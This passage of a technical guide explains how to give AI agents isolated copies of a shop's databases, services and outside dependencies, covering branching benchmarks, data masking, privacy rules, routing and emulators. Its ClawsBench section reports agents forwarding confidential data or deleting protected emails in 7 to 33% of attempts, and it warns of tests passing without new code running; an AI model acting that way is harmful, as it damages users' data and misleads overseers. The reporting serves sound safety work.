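| Dolt | all | all | all | 170 | unfinished |
| Tiger | some | all | 16 | some | could not run |
| Xata | could not run | could not run | could not run | could not run | could not run |
| PostgreSQL 18 file cloning | could not run | all | could not run | could not run | all |
| PostgreSQL transactions | could not run | all | could not run | could not run | all |

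No system completed all five workloads, but the reasons varied. Neon stopped because its hosted service allowed only 20 active branches. Tiger ran into undocumented request rate limits, and Xata's staff switched off the researchers' access during the tests. The results for Tiger and Xata are therefore weak evidence about block-level branching itself, although both were far slower than the others at creating a branch. PostgreSQL's cloning failed whenever one worker tried to clone a database that another was still connected to.

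A transaction can act as a temporary branch, with savepoints the agent can return to. But returning to a savepoint discards everything done since, so this works only if the agent never needs two branches at once. Leaving a transaction open while the agent computes its next step also makes PostgreSQL keep old row versions that it would otherwise remove.

Ang and colleagues then compared Neon and Dolt on smaller versions of the workloads that both could finish. Dolt was slowest relative to Neon on joins and reads of a range of rows, where it took between 5 and 4,000 times as long. Neon took up to 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and up to 1,500 times as long to switch to one. Dolt was also faster at looking up a single row, because Neon's answers had to cross a network.

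The benchmark tested Neon and Dolt under different conditions. In a shorter paper on the benchmark, Ang, Weldon and colleagues (2026) explain that they couldn't get Neon's open-source version to run reliably, so they used the hosted service, while Dolt ran on a server they controlled. Neon's branching times therefore include network delays and the time its control system takes. Its read times also include network delays, but it still led in joins and range reads.

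The storage results show how much space filling in a column can take. In software development, Neon used 4.0 GB, about 43 times Dolt's 93.1 MB. Neon had completed only a quarter of the steps, so it used roughly 160 MB per step, compared with less than 1 MB for Dolt. In data cleaning, Dolt used more than Neon, 94.1 MB against 4.7 MB, partly because it wrote a new column's default value into every row, while PostgreSQL stored it once. These numbers are rough because Neon updates its storage figures only once an hour, but they agree with the calculation for the shop.

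#### The reply from Dolt's developers

DoltHub, the company behind Dolt, responded to the criticism in *BranchBench Database Benchmarking for Agentic Workflows* (2026). It acknowledged that there was no good excuse for a query that took 4,000 times as long, and said that most of the slower queries were within a factor of two to five. Three weeks later, DoltHub's *BranchBench Performance Update* (2026) explained two of the worst results.

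One query read about 100 neighbouring orders. It took 1,032 milliseconds in Doltgres and 1.5 in ordinary PostgreSQL, because Doltgres did not use its index for this kind of condition and read all 150,000 orders each time. After this was fixed, the query took 1.58 milliseconds. The other query, from the simulation workload, joined two tables. Doltgres used a slow method for the join and took 44.5 seconds, compared with 0.2 for PostgreSQL. After several improvements it took 4 seconds, still about 18 times as long as PostgreSQL.

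Ang and colleagues attributed the slow reads to the tree, which Dolt has to walk for every query. DoltHub found that much of the gap came from ordinary faults in how the program planned its queries. The remaining 18-fold gap may be due more to the design, although DoltHub notes that PostgreSQL spreads such a query over several processors and Doltgres doesn't.

#### Results since the spring

*Branchable Databases Aren't Ready for Agentic Workloads* (DAPLab, 2026) notes that the benchmark's experiments date from March 2026, and newer systems have since done better. *Chronos* (Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues, 2026) presents a layer that adds branches to existing databases. The layer completed all five workloads. It gives each branch a range of numbers and labels every row version with the numbers for which it is visible. Suppose the original database has the numbers 0 to 99 and a branch receives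 40 to 69. An order labelled 0 to 99 is visible to both. When the branch changes the order, Chronos keeps the old version for 0 to 39 and 70 to 99 and adds a new version for 40 to 69. Each query needs only a simple extra condition, however many branches there are. In tests on PostgreSQL, this method reduced transactions per second by a factor of 1.18 to 1.75.

Chronos would still be a poor fit for the shop. It doesn't yet support database-enforced rules about the data, and the warehouse task is to introduce one. Workloads with many schema changes also gain less from Chronos because it copies the physical tables.

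Ordinary PostgreSQL with Btrfs snapshots also completed all five workloads in Zhou and colleagues' tests, a more useful result for the shop. The earlier clones had failed on three, perhaps because they relied on PostgreSQL's own cloning command, which can't run while other connections are open. The Btrfs clones took nearly a thousand times as long to create as Chronos branches, and the tree search took 16.7 times as long. But queries on the clones ran at PostgreSQL's normal speed, and the wait for each clone matters little when an agent makes ten branches in a day. Neon, now limited to 25 branches, completed only failure reproduction.

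Gou and colleagues, most of whom work for the database company MatrixOrigin, built Git4Data into the company's database. Git4Data never alters stored files, so a clone only needs a new list of them. Cloning a 100 GB table took 0.2 seconds and 314 KB, while copying the rows took 115 seconds and 34 GB. Git4Data ran four of the BranchBench workloads 8 to 18 times as fast as Dolt, with five agents per workload and about 47 million rows. It finished the simulation with 1,000 agents in 400 seconds, while Dolt didn't finish within two hours.

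Gou and colleagues then repeated the tests with ten times as much data. Software development took only 2.9 times as long, but failure reproduction took 13.5 times as long because its repairs rewrite an entire table. No branching design eliminates the time that rewriting takes, and the shop's task has the same problem.

Few teams need a thousand branches today. DAPLab says that production use doesn't yet put much strain on these databases, and the average of ten branches on Lakebase supports this. BranchBench's orders table is also tiny compared with the shop's. For a handful of branches of a large database, it matters more that the branch runs real PostgreSQL and that rewriting the orders table is practical for the team.

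### Masking customer data

Every method except invented data gives the agent the customers' names, addresses and order histories. Whatever the agent reads also goes to the company that runs the language model, unless the shop runs the model itself. The agent can come across personal data without looking for it. For example, when PostgreSQL rejects an order because the warehouse field is empty, the error message can include the whole row.

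Masking replaces personal details with harmless ones. A masking program might turn Maria Keller of 14 Mill Lane into Anna Berg of 3 Test Street. It has to make the same replacement everywhere, or Maria's orders will no longer match her account. It usually keeps the format, so that an email address still looks like one. Columns with a fixed meaning are fairly easy to mask. Free text is much harder, because a delivery note may contain a line like "ring Maria on this number if nobody answers".

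Masking also removes irregularities from the data. Real customer tables contain accounts whose email addresses differ only in capitalization, names garbled by an old import, and addresses with no postcode. A program that replaces each field with a clean invented value removes these oddities, so a change that would fail on them in production succeeds on the clone. Upsun describes an employee's account on its own service that is so old, and has so many past changes in its data, that it triggers faults nobody can reproduce with a new account. Heavy masking could remove the history that makes this account useful.

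Masking can also distort the shop's test in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose the workers choose the warehouse nearest to the customer's postcode, and 90% of customers live near the old one. If the masking program replaces postcodes at random, the orders split about evenly between the two warehouses. The agent then tests the index on a different split of orders from the one in production, and may judge the index more or less useful than it is. Keeping the first part of each postcode would preserve the split, but would also reveal roughly where each customer lives.

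Upsun lets its customers choose which fields to mask, and masks them whenever it clones production data into a test environment. It reports that some teams mask everything sensitive, while others keep more of the original data and restrict who can reach it. A team can also combine masking with restricted access. The agent works on a masked branch until its script runs without errors. Then an ordinary program, with no language model, runs the finished script on an unmasked branch, and an authorised employee reads the errors. If three garbled postcodes break the script, for example, the employee adds three invented rows with the same defects to the masked data, and the agent continues working on the script.

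On a branching database, it is best to mask the customer data once, on a parent branch, and create the agents' branches from that parent. If masking rewrites 10% of a 500 GB database and 20 branches each change another 2%, masking every branch separately would use 1,700 GB of storage in total, while masking the parent would use 750 GB. Masking the parent is also safer because no agent's branch is ever unmasked, even for a few minutes. But the original details remain in the parent's history, so if the database can branch from a past moment, the team has to stop the agent from choosing a moment before the masking.

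### Rules on live data in test systems

Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) indirectly limits tests with real personal data, although the regulation doesn't forbid them or mention test databases. A company may use personal data only for purposes compatible with the one it collected the data for. It must use no more data than it needs, keep the data no longer than necessary, and protect it.

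The EU's Court of Justice applied these principles to a test database in 2022, in a case about the Hungarian telecoms company Digi. After a server fault in 2018, Digi had copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database and never deleted the copy. In 2019 an ethical hacker got into Digi's systems and reached the data of some 322,000 people. The court held that testing and correcting errors can be compatible with the purpose the data was collected for, depending on such things as how closely the purposes are linked and what customers would expect. It also ruled that a company may not keep the test database longer than the tests and corrections take.

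This makes a branch that lasts an afternoon much easier for the shop to defend than a staging database filled with real customers' data two years ago. The shop should set an expiry date when it creates each branch. Masked data may still fall under the GDPR. If the shop keeps a key that links Anna Berg back to Maria Keller, the data are pseudonymised under the regulation and are still personal data for the shop. Only data from which nobody can reasonably identify a person are exempt. If the agent's model runs at another company, that company will normally be processing personal data for the shop, which requires a contract under Article 28.

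Payment cards have a stricter rule. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) binds companies that handle card data through their contracts with banks and card networks. Requirement 6.5.5 of version 4 prohibits live card numbers in test environments unless the company protects those environments like the production systems that hold card data. If an agent's clone contained live card numbers, the clone and whatever stores the agent's output would need the same controls and audits as those production systems. A shop that lets its payment provider handle card numbers mostly avoids this, but it should still search its free-text fields because customers sometimes type card numbers into order notes.

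ISO/IEC 27001 is a voluntary standard for managing information security, and many business customers expect their suppliers to be certified to it. The 2022 edition requires companies to separate test systems from production (control 8.31) and to select, protect and manage test information appropriately (control 8.33). The more specific companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, recommends a separate approval each time someone copies live data into a test system, a log of the copying, masking of sensitive details, and deletion of the copied data as soon as the test is over. ISO/IEC 27002 was written with people in mind, and a separate approval for each of an agent's 20 branches would be impractical. A workable reading is that a person approves each refresh of the masked parent database, and the system logs every branch that an agent makes from it.

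When Maria Keller asks the shop to erase her data, deleting her row in production doesn't remove it from older branches of the database, or from the shared blocks that those branches still use. Deleting the branches may not remove it either. In the BranchBench tests, Dolt kept the full history of branches that the workers had deleted. The shop has to find out how long its database keeps such history and how to clear it.

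## Starting the whole stack in a consistent state

The shop can now clone its worker machines and branch its database. If the team just starts these copies side by side, they probably won't work together, because they come from slightly different moments, they hold the addresses of the originals, and some won't start until others are ready.

### A queue five seconds newer than the database

Suppose the team copies the database at noon and the queue five seconds later, during a sale that brings in 40 orders a second. The checkout writes each order to the live database and puts its jobs on the queue, so the copied queue can hold jobs for up to 200 orders that are missing from the copied database.

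When a cloned worker takes one of these jobs, it looks for the order, finds nothing and reports an error. The agent has just changed the workers' settings, so it may well attribute the error to that change. Test orders make things worse because PostgreSQL usually numbers new rows with a counter, and the copied counter continues from its noon value. The test orders therefore get numbers that production has since given to real orders. A job for an order that a customer placed at 12:00:04 may then find the agent's test order under the same number, and the worker books a delivery for the wrong order without reporting an error.

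Copying the queue before the database causes different faults. The copied database may contain up to 200 orders with no jobs in the copied queue, so the cloned workers never ship them. The live workers have also finished some jobs that are still in the copied queue, and the cloned workers repeat them. The agent is less likely to notice these faults, because every job in the copied queue has a matching order in the copied database.

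Copies form a consistent snapshot if together they show a state that the whole system could have been in. For the shop, every job in the copied queue must have its order in the copied database, and every order there must have its jobs either waiting in the copied queue or already done. The copies don't have to come from the same instant. The five-second gap does no harm if nobody places an order and no worker finishes a job during it.

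Transactions keep a single database consistent. But the checkout writes to PostgreSQL and to the queue in separate operations, and no transaction covers both, so neither system records which of its states matches a given state of the other. *Agentic Data Environments*, by Ang and colleagues, lists consistent snapshots across such components as an unsolved research problem.

K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published a method in 1985 for cooperating programs to record a consistent snapshot. One program records its state and sends a marker along each of its connections. When another program receives its first marker, it records its own state before handling anything that arrives behind the marker, and then sends markers of its own. The snapshot also includes messages already in transit over other connections. This works only if every program can process the markers and every connection keeps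 messages in order. PostgreSQL and an ordinary job queue don't exchange such markers.

A simpler option is for the shop to delay new orders and stop the workers for the second or two that the snapshots take. Another is to take the snapshots at four in the morning. At one order a minute, a five-second gap would affect 0.08 orders on average instead of 200.

The clone should probably start with an empty queue instead of a copy of the real one. A script then creates a new job for every order in the copied database that has no delivery booking, so the jobs and orders match because both come from the same snapshot. The cache can also start empty because the services can recompute its contents, though the first tests will run slowly. The team would need a copy of the real queue only to investigate a problem with the queue itself, such as a malformed job that keeps failing.

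### What the copy has to include

Ang and colleagues argue for copying everything a live session depends on, directly or indirectly. To find all of it, one would start with the agent's session, add the files it has open, the tables it has changed and the programs it is connected to, then add whatever those depend on, and so on until nothing new turned up.

Their example is an agent working in a Python process with an open database connection. The agent has loaded data, installed packages and looked up the database's tables and columns, and is about to try several table designs. If the environment copies only the database, the Python process may still hold a list of columns that no longer matches the database. If it copies only the Python process, both copies of the process write to the same database, and changes from one experiment appear in the other. The environment therefore has to copy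 both, in states that are consistent with each other.

Copying too little therefore gives inconsistent or corrupt results, while copying everything uses too many resources. Ang and colleagues propose copying each component with its own method where it has one, such as database branching, and using operating-system checkpoints for the rest. The agent and the environment would jointly determine how much state a task needs. This is still mostly a plan, because nobody has a general way to automatically find the smallest set of state that is sufficient for a task.

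The rule also misses the forgotten script that imports phone orders. Following dependencies outward from the agent's session leads to the database, the queue and the services that the checkout calls, but nothing in the session depends on the script, which instead depends on the orders table. Because the agent is about to change that table, the team also has to trace dependencies backwards, from everything the agent will alter to everything that uses it. If PostgreSQL logs all connections for a week, for example, the log will show an account that connects every night.

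Tracing the dependencies in both directions shows that the warehouse task needs almost the whole shop. The agent could leave out the web pages and send test orders straight to the checkout, but the checkout still needs the baskets and accounts, and the baskets need the catalogue.

### Starting the services

For years, some companies gave each developer a full copy of the stack. Lyft's Devbox tool built one on the developer's own computer. According to InfoQ (2022), a single command downloaded the packages and program images, installed them and filled the databases with starting data. Lyft later moved these copies to larger rented machines and called them Onebox.

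Full copies become harder to run as a system grows. Some teams at Uber used to start all the relevant services and databases on one machine, until the number of containers made this too expensive (Uber, 2024). SeatGeek, which sells event tickets, also had trouble with costs and start-up times. SeatGeek also notes that a tool can't start a new instance of an old database that nobody has touched for years, because no file describes the database well enough.

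The shop has only six services, so a full copy is still practical. The team could start it in this order:

1. Create a separate private network with its own name service, which translates names such as "orders-db" into network addresses.
2. Start PostgreSQL from the branch and wait until it accepts queries.
3. Start an empty cache and an empty queue.
4. Load the services' settings, with new passwords and with test addresses for outside companies.
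5. Start the accounts, catalogue and baskets, then the checkout, then the web pages.
6. Place one test order and check that it reaches the database and the queue.
7. Create the jobs for unshipped orders and start the workers, with scheduled jobs switched off.

The wait in step 2 is necessary because a program can be running without being ready. A PostgreSQL branch taken from a live disk refuses connections until it has reapplied the changes in its log. If the checkout starts in the meantime and gives up after one failed connection, the agent sees a broken checkout even though the checkout's code is fine.

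A fixed startup order doesn't help if two services depend on each other. Suppose the checkout won't start until it can reach the accounts service, and the accounts service won't start until it can load recent orders from the checkout. This problem never shows up in production, because engineers replace one service at a time while the other keeps running. Starting the first full copy may be the first time in years that anyone has started the whole shop from nothing. Engineers usually fix the problem by making each service start anyway and keep retrying the connection.

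**Addresses and certificates.** If the services find each other by name, the clone's name service can map the old names to new addresses, and most settings can stay as they are. Any numerical address that someone has typed in will still point at production. Certificates, the files programs use to prove their identity to one another, are each valid for particular names. If the clone keeps production's names and certificates, its services will trust one another, but the cloned checkout can also pass for the real one if it ever reaches production. The team should therefore issue new certificates from an authority that only the clone trusts. Uber gives its test copies their own verified identities.

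**Settings outside the code.** Many of the settings that determine the shop's behaviour are stored outside the program images and Terraform files. Passwords may be in a separate vault, and the switches that turn features on for some customers may be in a web console. If the clone uses the default switches, it may run a delivery calculation that production stopped using in spring, and the agent will test the wrong code. Uber attributes up to 30% of its incidents to configuration changes, so a clone with the wrong settings leaves out a common cause of incidents.

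**Cloud quotas.** Cloud providers limit how much each account may use. AWS, for example, allows five private networks per region by default. If production uses one and each clone has its own, the fifth clone fails at step 1. Quotas on processors are more dangerous, because clones in the same account may use up the allowance that production needs when a sale starts. Running clones in a separate account avoids this, but that account needs its own quota increases before the first test. Database branching services also have limits, such as the cap on active branches that stopped Neon in BranchBench.

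### Duplicating only the changed services

Large companies with hundreds of services often keep one shared environment running and duplicate only the services a developer has changed. Suppose the shop's agent has written a new version of the checkout. The team starts that version next to the existing one and labels the agent's test requests "agent-7". Those requests go through the shared web pages and baskets service. When the baskets service calls the checkout, a router sends labelled requests to the new version and all others to the old one.

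Every service has to pass the label on with each call it makes. Standard software for tracing requests already carries such labels, called "baggage". InfoQ (2025) describes an example at the fitness-booking company ClassPass, where the shared system uses baggage to follow requests to several versions of a service.

Lyft adopted this method after Onebox. Kaufman, a Lyft engineer, describes in a conference talk how the company overrides the normal routing by attaching data to requests. Signadot, which sells software for this purpose, presents the method in *How Lyft and Razorpay share development environments with hundreds of developers* as a way to run new code against an environment that is always up to date.

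Uber went further and put the test versions inside production. *Simplifying Developer Testing Through SLATE* (Srivastava, Srivastava and Rathi, 2022) describes how a developer starts one or more changed services in an environment that lasts two days by default. These test versions use production for every other service. A gateway at the edge of Uber's network reads the label on a request and looks up which services have a test version. It adds their addresses to the request, and a program on each host redirects the calls. Only test accounts can send requests to a test version, so a test ride never involves a real passenger.

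An earlier article by Uber gives three reasons not to build a second full stack: it needs its own hardware, it drifts away from production, and teams that share it break one another's tests.

The food-delivery company DoorDash had all these problems with its staging environment. Banda (2022), in *Moving e2e testing into production with multi-tenancy for increased speed and reliability*, reports that staging had no alerts for whole customer journeys. It also had no realistic data, because privacy rules prevented the company from simply copying production's. Teams began to skip staging and release directly to production, so it lacked features that customers already had. Other teams used it to try out unstable versions. DoorDash then moved its end-to-end tests into production, where test customers can't order from real restaurants and test orders don't go to real couriers.

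Uber's environments described above share their infrastructure with BITS, an automatic system that runs several thousand tests across more than 1,000 services before developers merge their changes. It also runs each test on the current code, so a failure in both runs suggests that the environment or the test is at fault. Uber says that incidents per 1,000 code changes fell by 71% in 2023 as part of its testing efforts, though the figure doesn't separate the effect of BITS from that of Uber's other changes that year.

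*Testing asynchronous workflows using OpenTelemetry and Istio* (2025), published by CNCF, the foundation behind Kubernetes, reports that the saving over separate full environments is often more than 85%, but doesn't explain how the figure was calculated. The approach takes a lot of preparation, because every service must carry the label and every shared component must respect it. The shop has only six services, so copying them all would probably be easier.

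### Shared data, queues and background jobs

Stateless services, which keep no data of their own, are more widely deployed than stateful ones, according to ;login: (2019), the magazine of the computing association USENIX. Stateless services are easy to duplicate. Two versions of a web page can run side by side for months, but they can't as easily use separate versions of the orders table.

DoorDash keeps test users' data in a second database and also marks each row with the test it belongs to. Uber either sends test traffic to a separate store or marks the test rows in the production database. Neither kind of marking helps with the warehouse task, because a column can't be required for test orders and optional for other orders.

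A separate test database may also have different rules from production. DoorDash requires a phone number for every real customer but made it optional in the test database, so that tests don't need a unique number for each user. That is sensible for most tests, but the shop's task is to introduce this kind of rule. If the test database has looser rules, the checkout could pass its tests while writing orders that production would reject.

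The shop could give the new checkout its own database branch, much as Uber lets a service's settings file specify separate databases and queues for tests. The test orders would then exist only on the branch. If the shared accounts service reads the main database to show a customer's past orders, it won't find the test orders, and the agent may look for a fault that doesn't exist. This is Ang and colleagues' problem of copying too little. The shop could fix it by also duplicating the accounts service and any other service that reads orders, but the partial copy would then be nearly a full one.

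**Queues.** *Setting up Kafka multi-tenancy* (Zhong, Gud and Herrera, 2024) warns that a test program that processes production messages can cause inconsistent data and even outages. Kafka is a message system in which programs that read the same stream can form a group and divide the messages. If one test program joined a group of nine production programs, roughly a tenth of the real messages would go to untested code.

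DoorDash therefore puts each test version in its own group. Every group receives all the messages, and each worker keeps only those whose label matches. The production worker skips a test message if the test version it is meant for is running. If that version isn't running, the production worker can handle the message so that it doesn't go unprocessed. A new test version starts with the latest message so that it doesn't read through everything already in the stream.

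This depends on every group seeing every message. Many simple job queues hand each job to only one worker, and a test worker that received someone else's job would have to put it back. For these queues, it is safer to give each test its own. CNCF describes this compromise, in which tests share the queue software but have separate queues. It saves less, because each test then needs its own copy of every program that reads from or writes to those queues.

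**Background jobs.** Only work that starts with a labelled request can receive a label. The nightly import of phone orders doesn't start with a request, so it has no label and runs the old code against the shared database. Work that starts with a labelled request can also lose its label along the way. Srivastava and colleagues explain that Uber's developers store the label inside the message, so that the program that later picks up the message can restore the label. Uber also had to give test versions separate task lists in its job scheduler, because test versions start with production settings and would otherwise have taken production jobs.

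Some services elect one of their running copies as leader to do work that must happen only once. If the agent's test version won the election, it could send the shop's reminder emails to every real customer. Uber keeps test versions out of these elections.

When Uber's routing information is unavailable, a test request goes to the production version of the service. This doesn't harm customers, but it can mislead the agent, because the old code handles the request correctly and the test passes without running the new code. Uber's developers can see which versions a request reached, and an agent should have to check this before it reports success.

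CNCF adds that the method may not suit tests of the infrastructure itself, such as a new version of the queue software, because every test uses the same infrastructure. And if the shared environment is production, the agent's code runs among the live services with many of their settings, which aspectrr wanted to avoid. The shop could still use routing inside a clone. Several agents working only on the code of different services could share one full clone, and each would start just the services it had changed. The agent with the warehouse task would need its own clone.

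### Copying a production network

Microsoft had to decide where a copy of an entire production network should end. *CrystalNet* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes the system the company built so that its engineers could rehearse network changes. CrystalNet runs the manufacturers' own router and switch software in containers and virtual machines, and loads it with the production devices' configuration. It could start a copy of thousands of devices within minutes. A copy of one of Microsoft's largest data-centre networks needed about 500 rented virtual machines, which together cost around $100 an hour.

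Two years later, a talk at NANOG (2019), a conference of network operators, described a copy of about 5,000 production routers made with Microsoft's Open Network Emulator. The engineers had to migrate more than 30 regions while customers were using them. They could go through the whole procedure step by step on the copy, reset the copy, try another version of the procedure and train colleagues.

Most changes affect a small part of a network, so CrystalNet can copy only that part. Beyond the edge of the copy, simple programs repeat the routes that the real neighbouring devices were announcing when the copy was made. These programs never react to anything, so the result is correct only if nothing the copied part sends out would, in the real network, affect what it receives.

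BGP, the protocol routers use to exchange information about which addresses they can reach, often guarantees this. Each BGP announcement lists the numbered groups of devices it has passed through, and a router discards any announcement that already lists its own group. If all the devices at the edge of the copy belong to one group, an announcement that leaves the copy can't re-enter it. The edge is also safe if its devices belong to several groups that can't reach one another through the part of the network left out of the copy. Choosing such an edge cut the cost by more than 90% in Microsoft's examples.

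The guarantee depends on engineers leaving those lists alone. *Crescent* (Gao, Abhashkumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, often removes or rewrites entries, which contributed to 15% of its incidents. CrystalNet also extends a copy mainly from the changed devices up towards the core of the network, but many of ByteDance's incidents involved several data centres below the core. Gao and colleagues estimate that CrystalNet's way of choosing the edge could have missed about 60% of the incidents. They were presenting their own system, but they based the estimate on three years of real incidents.

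Crescent copies every core device, because more than 90% of the incidents caused by changes happened on them. It copies only a sample of the rest, which is possible because they follow standard templates. The copy contains less than 2% of ByteDance's devices, but that is still thousands, and they fill four servers, each with 128 processor cores and 500 GB of memory.

A new copy takes about an hour to start, so ByteDance keeps several running and updates their configuration every day. Connecting another device to a running copy takes about two minutes. The production configuration doesn't work unaltered on the copied devices, so Crescent renames network ports, removes an encryption command that stops one routing protocol from starting, and reduces the maximum packet size. Incidents per thousand changes fell steadily after ByteDance introduced Crescent, though the company's network and procedures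 were changing at the same time.

CrystalNet's test for a safe edge is also useful for the shop. A clone can use a recorded list of public holidays from the delivery company, because nothing the clone does changes the list. It can't rely on recorded replies from the payment provider in the same way, because whether a charge succeeds depends on the card and amount the checkout sends.

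## Payment, email and other services that cannot be copied

The team can copy whatever runs in the shop's own cloud account. The payment provider, the email sender and the delivery company run their systems on their own machines, and the shop can only send them requests and read the replies. The clone can't include these systems, so it needs a substitute to respond when the copied checkout tries to charge a card.

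Most companies depend on more outside services than this. An identity provider, which handles sign-in for other companies' websites, usually sends customers back only to web addresses the company has registered, and these don't include a new clone's address. Accounting and customer-support software runs on the vendor's servers, though some vendors supply test copies. The shop also can't copy the cloud provider's control interface, which Terraform uses to create servers and change permissions, but it can open a second cloud account and use the real interface there.

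Ang and colleagues suggest that outside services could offer versioned interfaces, so that a branch of the shop would get its own branch of the payment provider. Until they do, a test environment has to approximate those services.

### The provider's test mode

Many payment providers run a test version of their service that accepts the same requests but moves no money. At Stripe, for example, the key a program sends with each request determines whether the payment is real, as Stripe's *Testing use cases* explains. If the team puts a test key in the clone's settings, the checkout code can stay the same. The agent pays with test card numbers that have fixed outcomes, such as success, insufficient funds or a stolen card. Stripe can also simulate refunds and disputes, and by default it doesn't email customers from a test environment.

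The payment service keeps test and live data separate, so every old order in the cloned database refers to a live payment that the test version doesn't have. If the agent tries to refund last week's order, it gets an error and may start looking for a fault in the refund code. To test a refund, it has to place a new order on the clone and refund that one.

Test modes are also unsuitable for heavy traffic. Stripe's *Rate limits* gives a general limit of 100 requests a second in live mode and 25 in a test environment. If the agent imitates 10 orders a second and the checkout sends three different kinds of payment request for each, the total of 30 requests a second is within the live limit but over the test limit, so Stripe will refuse some of them. *Rate limiting*, from the payment company Omise, adds that test requests don't go through the payment gateways behind the service, so their speed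 differs from that of live requests. Omise's page and Checkout.com's *Can I use the sandbox environment for load testing?* recommend load testing against simulated replies with a realistic delay.

Some rules apply only to real payments. Paddle has to approve a website before the site can take live payments, but not before it takes test payments. A test can also miss a mistake in the shop's own software. According to Stripe's *Testing*, Stripe doesn't check a card's security code when the request leaves it out, so test payments still succeed if the agent's new checkout stops sending the code.

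Stripe's older test mode shares some settings with live mode, so an agent that changes a setting there may also change production. The newer test environments are fully separate, but an account can have only five. With 20 agents, each working on its own clone, four clones would have to share each environment. Clones of the same database give their next orders the same numbers, so a shared environment may end up with four unrelated payments for order 81,204.

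### Hand-written stand-ins

If an outside service has no usable test mode, the team can write a stand-in, a program that imitates the service during tests. A stand-in for the delivery company might accept every booking and return an invented tracking number. *Reverse Migration of Cloud Applications to On-premises* (2026) describes a stand-in for S3, AWS's file storage service, which lets a cloud application run on a company's own machines. It replaces only the S3 calls the application needs, with code that uses local files. The developers knew of ready-made substitutes but preferred something small that they could extend.

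A stand-in gives the team control that no outside company would offer. The team can set it to time out on every tenth booking, or to drop the connection just after accepting one, so that the agent can see whether the workers book the same delivery twice. The team can also roll it back with the rest of the clone.

A stand-in is only as accurate as its author's understanding of the service. Suppose the delivery company accepts parcels up to 25 kg, but the author believes the limit is 30. If the workers' code also uses 30, testing it against the stand-in won't reveal the error. This is more likely if the same agent writes both, because one misreading of the documentation ends up in both programs.

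Some tools generate stand-ins from the formal interface descriptions that many services publish. *MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) points out that these stand-ins get the format of the replies right but leave out the business rules. A generated payment service approves every correctly formed charge, whatever the card or amount.

### Replay and the request nobody recorded

Record and replay reuses a service's real replies, so nobody has to guess them. A tool such as WireMock or Hoverfly sits between the shop and the delivery company for a week and saves each request with its reply. During a test, the tool finds the saved request that best matches the new one and returns the saved reply.

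Every booking has a new order number and date, so the tool has to ignore some differences, and the team decides which fields must match. Now the agent's new workers book a delivery from the second warehouse. The shop has never shipped from there, so every recording has the old warehouse as the pickup address. If the pickup address must match, the tool finds no recording and returns an error, even though the booking may be fine. If the tool ignores the address, it returns the reply to some old booking and the test passes, even though the real company might refuse to collect from an address it doesn't know. More recordings wouldn't help, because the task is to do something the shop has never done.

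Zhang measured this problem in 110 test scenarios on three small systems, two of them well-known demonstration shops. In one shop, the payment service declines charges above $100, but replay approved a test charge of $100.01. Across all the scenarios, replay's success rate at returning the values a calling program would check was at most 1%.

Most teams would do better than that. Zhang deliberately chose scenarios outside the recorded traffic, and the recordings from the two demonstration shops contained no reply bodies, so replay had little to return. But even a method that adapted the closest match from a set of real replies reached only 7%. Replay is most useful for checking that existing functions still work, for example that the new workers can still book ordinary deliveries from the first warehouse.

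### ClawsBench

Researchers can also use recordings to check a stand-in, as *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) did with imitations of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack. The researchers wanted to test agents on office work without risking irreversible changes to real accounts. Each imitation is a separate program with its own small database and accepts the same kinds of requests as the real service. The researchers save the database before a task and compare it with the database afterwards, so they can see what the agent changed without relying on the agent's own report.

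They captured 169 pairs of requests and replies from real accounts. They compared the imitations' replies with the real ones, checking which fields were present, what type of value each held, and what else a request changed. They also wrote 328 automated tests so that later changes to the imitations wouldn't bring the differences back.

In the comparison, the researchers found 11 recurring classes of bug, which they fixed before testing any agents. The most common was that an imitation returned a complete record after a change, while the real service returned only a few fields. A program that reads one of the missing fields will work with the imitation but fail with the real service. Some imitations also returned an empty value for a field that the real service leaves out, or a fixed value where the real service calculates one. The researchers also documented 65 quirks of the real interfaces.

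The Calendar imitation has all 38 of the real service's operations, but Drive has 41 of 57 and Slack 45 of 83. The researchers also left two known differences between the imitations and the real services in place. Their tests mostly compare the form of the replies, and Li and colleagues don't report how often the imitations are wrong on requests outside the recordings. An imitation could therefore pass every test and still apply a wrong rule, like the 30 kg limit in the delivery stand-in. The recordings also go out of date. They were at most two weeks old when the experiments ran, but a shop that used the same method would have to keep making new ones.

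The agents' behaviour was a good reason to keep them off real accounts. In 24 of the 44 tasks, the agent could do harm, for example by forwarding confidential data or deleting protected emails. An agent scored zero for doing nothing and below zero for an irreversible harmful action. With full instructions, the models from early 2026 took harmful actions in 7 to 33% of their attempts at these tasks.

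### Emulators of the cloud

A cloud emulator is a ready-made stand-in for a cloud provider's services. LocalStack and Moto imitate many AWS services, and Azurite imitates Microsoft Azure's storage services. To use one, the team usually only has to change the address a program connects to.

Emulators make experiments easy to repeat. *Characterizing and Fixing Silent Data Loss in Spark-on-AWS-Lambda with Open Table Formats* (2026) describes tests that interrupt data jobs at chosen moments. The tests used LocalStack, an AWS emulator, because the timing would have varied on live AWS.

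In *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators* (2025), Mazhar, Alam and colleagues measured how closely emulators match the real services by sending the same sequences of calls to both and comparing the replies and stored data. They counted an operation as different if any call to it exposed a difference.

| Service | Emulator | Operations | Operations that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Blob (files) | Azurite | 72 | 31 (43%) |
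| Azure Table (simple database) | Azurite | 15 | 1 (7%) |
| Azure Queue | Azurite | 18 | 2 (11%) |
| AWS S3 (files) | LocalStack | 97 | 33 (34%) |
| AWS DynamoDB (database) | LocalStack | 53 | 27 (51%) |
| All five | | 255 | 94 (37%) |

The emulators' developers had certified 37 of the 94 as fully supported. About three quarters of the DynamoDB differences were features that LocalStack lacked. Missing features do little harm, since the agent gets an error immediately.

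It is worse when the emulator accepts something the real service would reject. Both emulators often accepted requests without the necessary authorisation. If the agent forgets to give the shop's workers permission to save delivery labels, it may not find out until production. Azure deletes a container (a top-level folder for files) in the background and refuses to create another with the same name until it has finished. Azurite deletes it immediately, so a script that deletes and recreates a container works on Azurite but can fail on Azure. When asked to restore a deleted container, Azurite gives the same reply as Azure but creates an empty one.

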